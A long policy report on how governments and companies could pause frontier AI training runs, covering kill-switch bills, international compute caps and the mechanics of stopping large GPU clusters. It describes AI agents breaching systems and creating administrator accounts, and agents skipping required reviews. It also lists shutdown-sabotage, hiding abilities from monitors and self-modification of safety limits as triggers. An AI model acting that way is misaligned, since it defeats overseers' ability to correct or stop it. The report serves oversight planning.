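A developer can stop only the copies of its model that it controls, not those that thieves have taken or other people have downloaded. Hugging Face, for example, used GLM-5.2, a model with published weights, to investigate the breach. It ran the model on its own computers, where GLM-5.2's developer could not switch it off.

This objection rules out relying on a developer's switch for published models. It has less force before release, when the weights should be in only a few places. After the breach, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model and restricted researchers' access to it (OpenAI, 2026). A training run is even easier to stop, because someone who stole an unfinished model would need a large cluster to continue training it. The ability to stop is therefore most valuable at the same stage as advance notice of a run.

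Shutdown can also hurt people who depend on the service. In TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot argues that large organisations run thousands of connected models, agents and services, and that shutting them all down because one agent misbehaved could do more damage than the agent. The executive would instead revoke that agent's passwords and its access to particular systems.

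Hugging Face's experience strengthens this objection. Its investigators first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked their requests because the requests contained real attack commands. If officials switched off commercial models during a large cyberattack, every defender without its own model would face the same problem.

The answer is to stop as little as possible. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells a switch that can halt one request, one session, one agent or, in an emergency, a whole company's account. Pausing a training run affects even fewer people, because no customers are using the unfinished model. OpenAI reported that the incident didn't affect the availability of its products, even though its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it forced the company to pause training (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

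A working switch could also be abused. In an interview for Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, said that government control over any information system is extraordinarily dangerous if officials misuse it. For example, an official might cut off a model because of its answers about the government. Congress considered an "internet kill switch" in 2010 but abandoned it, partly because of fears for free speech. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complained that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would control the switch.

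Building the means to pause training makes government abuse easier, because a government then needs only a new law or a private threat to use them. Companies can partly address this risk by keeping the controls themselves, and the law can help by limiting when officials may order a pause. OpenAI's engineers, for example, can stop a test without any official having access to the controls.

Hackers might attack a pause switch, and so might the AI agents it is meant to stop. OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created in Artifactory. If the controls for stopping the agents had been on the same network, the agents might have reached those too. Companies should keep the controls on separate systems and require more than one person to approve any change to them.

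Thierer also worries about a "false baseline of safety". Once the law requires a switch, companies may install one and stop there instead of competing to be safer than their rivals. A switch could also lead managers to take more risks. OpenAI relied on its sandbox when it ran the hacking test with reduced safeguards, and a company might rely on a stop button in the same way.

He is right that a company could satisfy a vague law with a document nobody has tried to follow. But despite competition, OpenAI had no fast way to find and stop its own models before July. A better law would require companies to run timed drills, such as finding and halting every copy of a named model within an hour, and to send the results to the authority. Companies could still compete to do better than the law requires.

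### Slowing the whole frontier

The case for planned slowing gained support on 28 July, when employees of the leading AI companies published the letter *Pacing the Frontier*, a week after OpenAI disclosed the breach. thezvi reprinted the text with 1,224 signatures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and Willison reported 1,324 on 2 August. The signers included Amodei, Kaplan and Pachocki, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

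The letter warns that AI may soon automate AI research and improve faster than people can understand or control it. It says society may need more time, but competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for setting the pace of AI development, but doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

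That restraint made the letter easier to sign. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said he didn't know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, but that having no plan for one would be negligent. Even so, an early count found that only 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed. The letter shows strong support among senior staff, but we can't tell from it what most employees think.

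Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligence, thought the letter was too soft. He argued that officials would immediately close a bridge if engineers disagreed this much about whether it was safe. He also doubted that security measures or oversight could contain machines that were improving themselves.

Amodei's September essay went further than the letter by calling for a slowdown now. His reasons were that AI was speeding up its own development and that the agents in the Hugging Face incident might have caused a catastrophe if they had been more capable. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He believed researchers could learn this from today's models, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

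He used "pacing" to mean giving companies time to make models safe and having outside evaluators confirm that they had, rather than halting training. His plan starts with evaluators inside each company, moves to limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and ends with seeking an agreement with China. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* reports that he asked for an antitrust exemption so that rivals could agree on limits. It also describes four possible levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

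The November essay proposed a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and pacing of the frontier. Freedom Bunker reports that the speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next. Anthropic already waits 14 days, except for safety work. It has also delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment.

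Enforcing a waiting period takes only the dates of training and internal use, which a reporting law could require. It doesn't take a shutdown switch, so slowing down this way is much closer to practical than a worldwide halt.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and questioned whether the industry should police itself. A delay that applied equally to everyone would help the leader keep its lead, which is a good reason for a public authority to set the rule, as Amodei proposed in November. But the lawmakers who led the writing of three state AI safety laws wanted companies to start without waiting for Congress. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they called coordinated pacing probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

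### If other countries carry on

A harder problem for planned slowing is that development may move abroad. Thierer points out that American law doesn't govern Chinese systems, and the British government gave a similar reason for rejecting a power to switch AI off. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

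A week-long emergency stop would delay a training run by about a week, which would barely reduce the American lead over Chinese models, but repeated delays would add up. Amodei put that lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If each new generation of American models added another 90 days of delay, and nothing else changed, a six-month lead would disappear after two generations. If each added 60 days, a 12-month lead would disappear after about six.

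Amodei's reply is to restrict China's access to advanced chips, make weights harder to steal and stop rivals from copying American models through distillation. Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the lead is larger than Amodei suggests, especially if China had to push the frontier forward itself. The New Indian Express is more sceptical, citing a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute of a two-player race in which the leader pauses while the follower sprints to catch up. In that model, the follower stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, rather than when it runs short of chips. Giving Beijing evidence about incidents might therefore do more than export controls, and the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents.

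Only an agreement that includes China fully answers the objection to a long pause, and the prospects for such an agreement are poor for now. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that President Trump rejected Amodei's proposed slowdown and that China's Global Times called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Al Ramiah and colleagues don't assume the political will exists, but they describe what a pause would require if governments wanted one.

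Researchers have been drafting such agreements for several years. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrowed from nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Scher and colleagues at MIRI produced a more detailed draft. The United States and China would lead a coalition, and each could check the other's compliance. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site.

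The limits on compute and chips complement each other. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s would reach 10²² FLOP in about 18 days but would need about five years to reach 10²⁴. A small group could therefore carry out a run that should have been monitored, but would struggle to complete a banned one without many more chips.

The ban would start at a tenth of the EU's threshold. It would rule out new runs as large as those behind DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. They expect the halt might last decades, so it goes far beyond the temporary pause that most signers of the July letter had in mind.

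Even this limit would soon become ineffective if algorithms kept improving. At the sixfold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimated, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take 10²⁴ in about two and a half years. The draft would therefore also restrict research that advances AI towards superintelligence, and use interviews and whistleblowers to help detect violations. Restricting research is much harder to enforce than a limit on chips, because a few researchers can work on an algorithm without a large building or a power station.

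The New Indian Express compares Amodei's speed limit to the 1963 test ban treaty, which left out underground nuclear tests because other countries couldn't reliably detect them from a distance. Satellites can't measure how fast an AI company is improving its models either. Chips are easier to count, but inspectors would still need to go inside a data centre to learn what the chips were being used for.

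Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would give up useful AI and the American lead, and impose costs on industry and financial markets. It would also risk leaks of sensitive information and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction intolerable. Someone who thinks the danger is much smaller, or that companies can manage it as they go, has good reason to reject the agreement. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and a halt lasting decades could delay many such cures.

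A government could reject that bargain and still want to know where the large clusters are, who is using them and whether their operators can stop a run. It would need the same information to negotiate a much milder agreement, such as a 90-day wait for both American and Chinese companies.

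## Who may order a pause, and on what grounds

Anyone drafting a power to pause AI must settle who may use it, what has to happen first, what they may order, how fast the company must comply, and how an order can be challenged and ended. Two proposals from 2026, one American and one British, address most of these questions in detail. Their sponsors were thinking mainly of models already in public use, so both proposals are poorly suited to stopping a training run.

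### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill in the U.S. House as H.R. 9917 the same week OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) presents it as a measure for AI systems that can cause catastrophic harm.

Under the text that the U.S. House of Representatives printed on 13 July, the Secretary of Homeland Security may order a pause. The Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but doesn't need their agreement. The company carries out the order itself. Anadolu Agency points out that the department would get no direct access to developers' servers. Hackers would therefore have no government switch to attack, but an order would work only if the company cooperated.

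The Secretary can act only after a "covered incident", which means that one of these things has happened:

- A system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- A system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and at least 10 people die or the economic damage reaches $100 million.
- A system hides an ability, intention or action from the tools that monitor it or can shut it down.
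- A system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights.

Only the second of these requires harm, and the fourth is very broad. Miller's *Cyber security* describes AI agents at the company HelmGuard that, without being asked, changed colleagues' code and skipped required reviews. On a literal reading, one such agent could expose the developer of its underlying model to a federal order. The main protection is that the order must be proportionate to the nature and urgency of the incident.

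The trigger is also too narrow because the incident must already have occurred. Under the bill, the Secretary is to consider requiring companies to be able to respond to a "credible risk" of an incident, but can't order them to respond until an incident has occurred. An official with good evidence that a model was about to cause a fatal accident might have to wait for the accident or persuade the company to act.

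Under the bill, companies would have to be able to stop inference, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts, and shut the system down. The Secretary would also consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model, giving it less compute, disabling one ability, or moving customers to a backup or an earlier version. Moving customers to an earlier version is especially useful because a hospital that relied on the model, for example, could keep working. The Secretary would have to consider whether a measure might disrupt critical infrastructure.

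A company under an order would have to preserve the weights, warn users and confirm compliance "as soon as practicable". The bill sets no deadline in hours. Officials would then check compliance through audits, operating data or inspections.

A company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million a day for other violations. At the maximum fine, a company with $500 million of annual revenue, the lowest figure the bill covers, would lose a year's revenue in 25 days. A company with $50 billion takes in about $137 million a day, so it could pay the maximum fine and keep most of its revenue. The department would have to hold a hearing before fining anyone. To force a company to act quickly, it could ask the Attorney General to go to court.

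A provision on minor breaches creates a more serious weakness. A violation caused by a technical defect doesn't count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. If a company's switch failed in a real emergency because of a software fault, the company could fix the fault four weeks later and pay nothing. Regular drills would expose such faults in advance, but the bill doesn't require any.

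A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and must obey the order in the meantime. The Secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. A company that asks at the last moment could therefore wait a week for a first answer, with its product switched off. The company can also petition a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order.

The bill doesn't explain how an order ends. It sets no expiry date and no test that a company could pass to restart its model. The Secretary must report to Congress on each order, but has no deadline for doing so.

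### Tests, unreleased models and training

The listed events do not count if they happen during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The Hugging Face breach helped to inspire the law but began in a test, so Anadolu Agency concluded that the breach would not necessarily have triggered it.

The exemption exists for a good reason. Testers provoke bad behaviour on purpose, and a company would test less if it risked a federal order every time they succeeded. But the exemption should end when a model gets out of the test environment. The government could argue that it already ends there, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. The company could answer that its test was "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define. Congress could settle this by exempting only events that stay inside the controlled environment.

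Another problem is that the bill might not cover unreleased models. It covers a company only if the company offers the technology to others and earned at least $500 million "from such technology" in the previous calendar year. If a court applied that test to each model separately, a model released in January 2027 would have earned nothing in 2026, and the bill wouldn't cover it until 2028. By then its developer might have replaced it. If the court looked at all of a company's AI products together, the bill would cover every large developer, but it still might not cover a model that no customer had used.

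The bill's remaining condition is that the computing power used to develop the system would cost more than $100 million at market prices. At $1.80 an hour for each H100, a training run on 100,000 chips meets this condition after about 23 days.

The bill also never mentions training, which is a larger difficulty. The powers it lists concern inference, users and shutdown. Government lawyers could argue that other actions are possible, because the bill says an order "may include" these. If a deployed model had deceived its monitors, a court might let the Secretary pause the training of a successor that was likely to have the same fault. That would be a bold reading of the bill, and it wouldn't help where no deployed model had shown such a fault.

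The Secretary would have to update the definitions of covered companies and technology within 90 days and then every year, taking account of what the models can do. Developers would probably sue if an update brought in models that the original definitions left out. It would be much safer to add "stop or suspend training" to the list of required abilities and cover models before release than to rely on an update.

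### The British amendment

Alex Sobel proposed his power as new clause 12 (NC12) of the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which sets security rules for essential services and the computer systems they depend on. Eleven other MPs sponsored the clause, including Labour, Conservative, Plaid Cymru and independent members. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems* describes the clause as a response to AI that poses a "catastrophic risk" to lives, essential services or national security.

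As published in UK Parliament's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), the clause would have allowed ministers to write regulations giving the Secretary of State the power to shut down data centres or the AI systems they run. The power would not have existed until ministers made those regulations. The Secretary of State could then have ordered a shutdown alone, with no duty to consult anyone first.

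To use this power, the Secretary of State would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that an important computer system had been compromised, that an AI system had caused or contributed to this, and that the result was a catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk included a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe harm to human life on a large scale. The minister could therefore have acted after a break-in but before anybody was hurt. The clause would have applied whether or not the AI was acting autonomously, so it would also have covered criminals who used a model to attack a power grid.

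NC12 offered fewer options than the American bill. Its central power was shutdown, and it listed no milder steps, such as slowing a model or moving users to an older one. A minister could have shut down one AI system rather than a whole data centre, which matters because the data centre may also serve banks and hospitals.

The clause was much better on preparation. Data centre operators would have had to install shutdown equipment, maintain a secure channel for receiving the minister's direction, and hold regular emergency exercises. Failing to do so would have been a criminal offence. If officials reasonably believed that an operator was committing that offence or was about to, the regulations could have let them close the premises or turn off the systems themselves. The clause set no deadline for obeying a direction, but an operator that had practised would have had little excuse for delay.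 Such exercises might have helped OpenAI, which took nine days to find every running copy of one family of models.

Within seven days of giving a direction, the Secretary of State would have had to explain it to Parliament and try to arrange a debate in each House. The High Court could have confirmed, changed or cancelled the requirements and ordered compensation. However, the clause expressly gave operators this route only when officials had used the enforcement powers, such as closing premises. An operator that obeyed the original direction would presumably have had to rely on ordinary judicial review.

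Before a data centre could resume work, its operator would have had to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another. A company would at least have known what it had to do to restart, unlike under the AI Kill Switch Act.

Sobel's clause came closer to a pause power than Lieu's bill because the required equipment and exercises extended to data centres used for training. But the minister could have used the power only in an emergency involving an AI system available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to providers of essential services. If an unreleased model had escaped from a laboratory and attacked British hospitals, the power would not have applied, however many people were in danger. A shutdown ordered because of another model would have stopped any training in the same building only as a side effect.

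### What ministers offered instead

The Commons considered NC12 on 16 June, along with more than a dozen other new clauses. The opening speeches were mostly about retailers, elections and dependence on foreign technology, according to the official record (Hansard, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). MPs did not add NC12 to the bill.

The government told the Lords in July that the bill already brought data centres under British security rules, according to Hansard. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, tabled an amendment to add an emergency shutdown power. He argued that ministers had no clear legal power to order a shutdown, and described the proposed power as a last resort that would be "democratically accountable", according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*.

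The government briefly seemed open to something similar. On 4 September, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious risks to national security. A week later the Cabinet Office rejected the kill switch. A spokesperson said that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models in the UK would not prevent people elsewhere from developing or misusing them (*UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack*, LBC, 2026). *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reported the same objection more bluntly.

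The objection is correct about development abroad. It is less convincing about an attack on British systems by a model running in a British data centre, which was one of the cases the amendment covered. Turning off that copy would help even if the developer kept other copies running in the United States.

Ministers were seeking a related power in the same bill. The House of Lords' *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be moved in Grand Committee* (2026) contains government amendments that would let ministers order providers of essential services to stop using a supplier's products, or to disable or modify them, if their use could threaten national security. The order would have to be necessary and proportionate, and the supplier could be based anywhere. The amendments don't single out AI, but a minister could presumably use them to make an electricity company disconnect from a model running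 in Virginia, though this wouldn't affect the model itself.

These proposed orders would have better safeguards than either kill switch. Ministers would normally have to consult the supplier first, give reasons and publish a notice, with exceptions for national security. They could later change or revoke an order, and would report each year on how many they had issued.

On 19 October the government tabled a clause specifically about AI. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, it is meant to help officials understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with detailed rules to follow after consultation. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, read it much more broadly, as letting the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and impose sanctions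 if they refused. On Smith's reading, the clause might cover a foreign developer because a British energy company used its model. Smith also criticised the government for introducing such a wide power at the last stage for substantial amendments.

Miller described it more narrowly, as a power to gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. When the MP Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example, he said he might have to reply in writing. Telecompaper, Smith and Miller all describe a power to investigate or test, but none describes a power to stop a model.

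The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reached much the same conclusion about British law as a whole. Its *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, lists ten gaps in the country's framework for AI safety, including the lack of powers to restrict or halt deployment and weak control over training and over companies' internal use of models before release. The committee also notes that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models, beyond the reach of British law.

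In Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, argues that a law forcing developers to accept independent testing could leave Britain without access to the best models. His concern is reasonable, since a small market has little power over a company that can leave it. But it applies more to routine duties than to an emergency power, because a company is unlikely to give up its British customers just because a minister could shut down a system that was attacking the country's hospitals.

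### Powers outside the two proposals

Before either of these proposals, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to carry out a full shutdown. The governor vetoed it in 2024. Such a requirement makes a shutdown possible, but lawmakers still have to decide who can order one.

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce halt training as well as release, so it covers the training period, which the AI Kill Switch Act leaves out. The Secretary would have to say where the danger lies, which would make it harder to issue a broad order on a vague suspicion.

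The US government has already restricted frontier models without passing either bill. In 2026 it used export controls to limit access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Hansard, Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, told MPs on 16 June that the United States had recently withdrawn foreign nationals' access to Fable 5, citing this as a warning about relying on American suppliers.

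The episode weakens Reynolds's case for restraint, because Washington withdrew access even though Britain had passed no AI safety law. It also shows how quickly a government with no specific power may turn to a law written for another purpose. Export controls determine who may receive a technology, so they suit a government worried about foreign users. They are a poor way to pause AI, because a developer can keep serving permitted customers and training the next model.

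### A run that fails its test

The invented training run from the sample report, which lasts from 1 March to 27 May 2027, shows how these powers would work. Example AI has told officials that it will stop the run if the model scores above 80% on a set of hacking tasks. On 13 April, halfway through, the model scores 84%. It has not escaped or harmed anyone, and no customer has used it. The company's managers decide that the test was flawed and continue the run.

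The table treats each proposal as if it were law.

| Power | Could an official stop the run? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Almost certainly not | The score came from a structured test, and the model has no users. |
| UK amendment NC12 | No | The model is not in use in Britain and has compromised nothing there. |
| UK clause of October 2026 | No | It concerns information and perhaps inspection and testing. |
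| SB 1047's shutdown duty | Not through this duty alone | The developer would have the means to stop, but has chosen not to. |
| FRONTIER Act | Possibly | The Secretary of Commerce could order a halt if the danger were serious enough. |
| US export controls, as used on Fable 5 | No | They would limit who could use the model. |
| EU AI Act | Not directly | The Commission could restrict the model in Europe, which might persuade the company to stop. |

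Only Example AI is certain to be able to stop the run. According to its own report, the head of security has the authority to halt it alone, but the managers might soon fire a head of security who defied them.

Moving the cluster from Ohio to Leeds would not change the British result, because the model would still be unreleased. Releasing the model would change the American result, because the Secretary of Homeland Security could then act if the model altered its own safety restrictions while working for a customer and its developer met the revenue test. By then, training would be over and thieves would have had a chance to steal the finished model.

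The FRONTIER Act is the most promising, but even its outcome is uncertain. If Example AI were large enough to have a licensed verifier, and the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk on 13 April, the verifier would have to refer the case to the Secretary by 16 April. That would leave 41 days of training in which to act. But it is hard to describe a half-trained model that has done well on a test and is still confined to a cluster as an imminent catastrophic risk, so a cautious verifier might wait for the next result.

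The company's failure to keep its own promise would be a better trigger. Example AI said it would stop the run if the model scored above 80%, the model scored 84%, and the run is continuing. Officials can establish this from records in an afternoon, without estimating the chance of a disaster. Companies would then have a reason to set their stopping conditions very high, so a regulator would need the power to reject conditions that no plausible model could meet. The law could also include a few triggers that don't depend on the company's promises, such as theft of the weights or loss of monitoring.

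The order could require Example AI only to pause the run while its staff and outside experts repeated the test. Since the sample report names a duty officer who can be reached at any hour, the law could reasonably require the company to confirm within a few hours that training had stopped.

An expiry date would protect the company from an official who neglected to lift the order. Under the British government's amendments, if ministers make urgent regulations to decide who can receive one of their security directions, those regulations lapse after 28 days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them. A pause order could lapse in the same way unless a judge extended it.

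For this run, 28 days would probably be too long for a first order. Leaving all 100,000 chips idle that long would cost about $121 million at $1.80 an hour per chip, and training would end on 24 June instead of 27 May. A seven-day pause would cost about $30 million, or less if the chips did other work, and should be long enough to repeat a set of hacking tests. If the second result fell well below 80%, the company could resume from its checkpoint. NC12's provision for compensation would be worth copying, because an agency that might have to pay for a careless order would have good reason to check the first result before issuing one.

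## Stopping a cluster: software, power and the grid

If an official ordered a seven-day pause of the invented run in Ohio, Example AI's duty officer would have to stop 100,000 chips without losing weeks of work or disturbing the electricity supply. Engineers can end the training in about a minute. Reducing the power safely takes longer, and cutting the electricity from outside may not stop the chips.

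### Ending the job

An engineer stops a training run by ending its job in the scheduler, the program that assigns chips to jobs. The best moment to do this is between two training steps, when every chip is working from the same version of the weights. A step takes about 20 seconds on a cluster of about 100,000 GPUs at Meta, according to *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), so the engineer doesn't have to wait long.

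The engineer should also save a checkpoint, which holds more than the weights. A common training method needs 14 bytes per parameter: 2 for the weight itself, 4 for a more precise copy, and 8 for two running averages that help the algorithm choose the next adjustment. For a model with a trillion parameters, that comes to 14 terabytes. Saving it would take 14 seconds at 1 terabyte a second, or 7 seconds at the 2 terabytes a second that Meta's storage for Llama 3 could sustain, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

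Finishing the step and saving the checkpoint therefore take little more than half a minute. Skipping the checkpoint makes sense only if engineers no longer trust the software, for instance because an AI agent has taken control of the servers that manage the job.

Training software can also undo a stop, because it normally treats missing chips as a fault and restarts the job from the latest checkpoint. Engineers have to turn off this automatic recovery before they end the job, or the run may resume within minutes.

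In most large training systems, the whole run halts if one chip fails. Salpekar and colleagues built a system that avoids this by dividing the cluster into 10 to 20 replicas, each with thousands of GPUs and its own copy of the model, spread across several buildings. If one replica fails, the others keep training, so switching off one building would slow the run but not end it. Stopping the whole run requires halting every replica, preferably through the service that tracks which ones are working.

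*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning design with separate clusters for generating a model's attempts at tasks, scoring them and training on them. If engineers halt only the training cluster, the model stops learning, but copies of it may keep working on their tasks. Agents carrying out tasks caused the Hugging Face breach, so in an emergency engineers should stop those copies first.

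### What a stop costs

If engineers stop a run without saving, they lose the work done since the last checkpoint. With a checkpoint every 30 minutes, the average loss is 15 minutes of work. The Meta system saves every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes, so its average loss would be similar. On 100,000 GPUs, 15 minutes is 25,000 GPU-hours, or about $50,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. Saving every ten minutes would cut that to about $17,000.

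A full restart at this scale also takes time, up to ten minutes according to Salpekar and colleagues. The software has to find working chips, load the checkpoint and run an unusually slow first training step. Setting up the connections between 98,000 GPUs alone takes about 200 seconds. Ten minutes of the whole cluster's time costs about $33,000.

An abrupt stop followed by an immediate restart would therefore cost about $83,000 on average. Leaving the cluster idle costs about $4.8 million a day, or $200,000 an hour, so after 15 minutes the idle time has cost more than the lost work.

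These figures are a reason to stop early when something looks wrong. If staff halted the run abruptly and found an hour later that the alarm was false, the mistake would cost about $283,000, less than 0.1% of the roughly $418 million that the whole 87-day run costs at the same price. A long pause would cost more, and the best way to reduce that cost is to finish the repeat tests quickly.

### Runs that stop by accident

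Large runs already stop often. Meta had 466 interruptions over 54 days of training Llama 3 on up to 16,384 H100s. It planned 47 of them, for example to update firmware. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours, and Meta attributed about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Staff needed to do significant manual work only three times, and the cluster spent more than 90% of its time on useful training.

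Recovery has improved since then. A later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs spent 95% to 97% of its time on useful training. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, reached 97% over three months on 9,600 GPUs, despite more than 38,000 detected failures.

At 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues expected a failure every 18 minutes. With a ten-minute restart each time, the cluster would train for eight minutes in every 18, or 44% of the time. By letting healthy replicas continue, they cut the delay to three minutes and raised useful training time to 80%. At one failure every 18 minutes, the invented run in Ohio would have about 7,000 failures before it finished.

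A developer would therefore find it hard to argue that a short pause would ruin a run. But nearly all the machines stay switched on during these interruptions, so the record is little evidence of how well they tolerate a sudden loss of power. Companies also achieved these results by making runs restart as quickly as possible, whereas a pause requires runs to stay stopped.

### Cutting the network or lowering the power

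If the scheduler fails, engineers can cut network connections. Disconnecting the cluster from the internet contains an agent that is attacking other systems, but training can continue. Cutting the links between the chips stops training because the chips can no longer exchange results at the end of each step.

The chips may stay busy for a while after the links go down. Salpekar and colleagues' system waits 60 seconds before treating an unresponsive chip as failed. A widely used Nvidia communication library waits ten minutes by default, according to *FFTrainer* (2025). Engineers should keep the connection to storage open, if they can, until they have saved a checkpoint.

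Lowering the power limit on each chip slows a run without stopping it. An H100 draws about 700 watts at full load and about 100 watts when idle, according to *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026).

The company Emerald AI has tested software that reduces a data centre's power use when the grid is short of electricity. In a trial described in *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (2025), the software cut the power use of a 256-GPU cluster in Phoenix, Arizona, by 25% for three hours. It did this by rearranging the work, without new hardware or batteries, and the jobs still met their agreed standards of service.

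A later trial used a 130-kilowatt GPU cluster, which is enough power to run fewer than 200 H100s at full load. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that the software could cut power quickly, keep it low for a sustained period and protect priority jobs. NVIDIA's *Blowing Off Steam* describes similar work by Emerald AI with Britain's National Grid and the cloud company Nebius.

These trials tested reducing power use, not shutting clusters down, and the clusters were hundreds of times smaller than the one in Ohio. The software also protects the most important jobs, which would probably include a frontier training run. Software set up in this way might therefore slow everything except the run that officials wanted to stop. The results are more useful for lowering a site's power gradually once training has ended.

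### Why a power cut may not stop the chips

Data centres have backup systems for power cuts. In Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, who designs data-centre power systems at Amazon Web Services, writes that when the grid's voltage drops, a switch operates within a fraction of a cycle of the alternating current. Batteries take over, so the computers keep working, and the generators receive a signal to start. If the utility disconnects the site to stop a training run, the same equipment will keep the run going.

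*Incident Review*, from NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, describes the main types of backup power. Some sites have large battery systems of 2 to 5 megawatts, while others put batteries of 3 to 4 kilowatts in the racks. The batteries last long enough to start a generator, which can run for as long as it has fuel. Another type uses a heavy spinning wheel to supply power while a diesel engine starts.

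A site with its own power plant may not need the utility. At one Texas development, two AI data centres of about 260 megawatts each share a wind farm's grid connection. The wider site also has 933 megawatts of gas turbines under construction that will not connect to the grid, according to White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers*. The utility could not stop any computers that ran on those turbines.

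To stop the chips by cutting power, someone has to open the breakers between the chips and every source of electricity, including the batteries. If the batteries are in the racks, staff have to switch off the racks. They should leave the cooling on until the chips have stopped, so that the chips don't overheat. Unless the chips have their own remote off switch, a government cannot do this without entering the site or relying on the operator.

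The table compares the methods. The times begin when staff act, and exclude the time needed to contact them and confirm the order.

| Method | Time until training stops | Side effects | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save a checkpoint, then end the job | About half a minute | Almost no lost work | Automatic recovery restarts the run |
| End the job at once | Seconds | Up to 30 minutes of lost work | Automatic recovery restarts the run |
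| Cut the links between chips | Seconds, though chips may stay busy for up to ten minutes | May prevent a final checkpoint | Replicas that are still linked carry on |
| Lower the chips' power limit | It doesn't stop | Slower training | The run simply takes longer |
| Switch off the racks | Seconds to minutes | Lost work and possible hardware faults | Replicas in another building carry on |
| Open the building's breakers | Seconds, if no backup supplies the chips | Stops every other service in the building | Batteries and generators take over |
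| Disconnect the site at the utility | Possibly never | Sudden loss of demand on the grid | Batteries, generators or a private power plant take over |

Staff should try the methods roughly in this order, moving to the next one if the run hasn't stopped within a few minutes. If an agent is attacking other systems, staff should instead cut its internet connection at once and deal with the checkpoint afterwards.

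### What happened in Virginia

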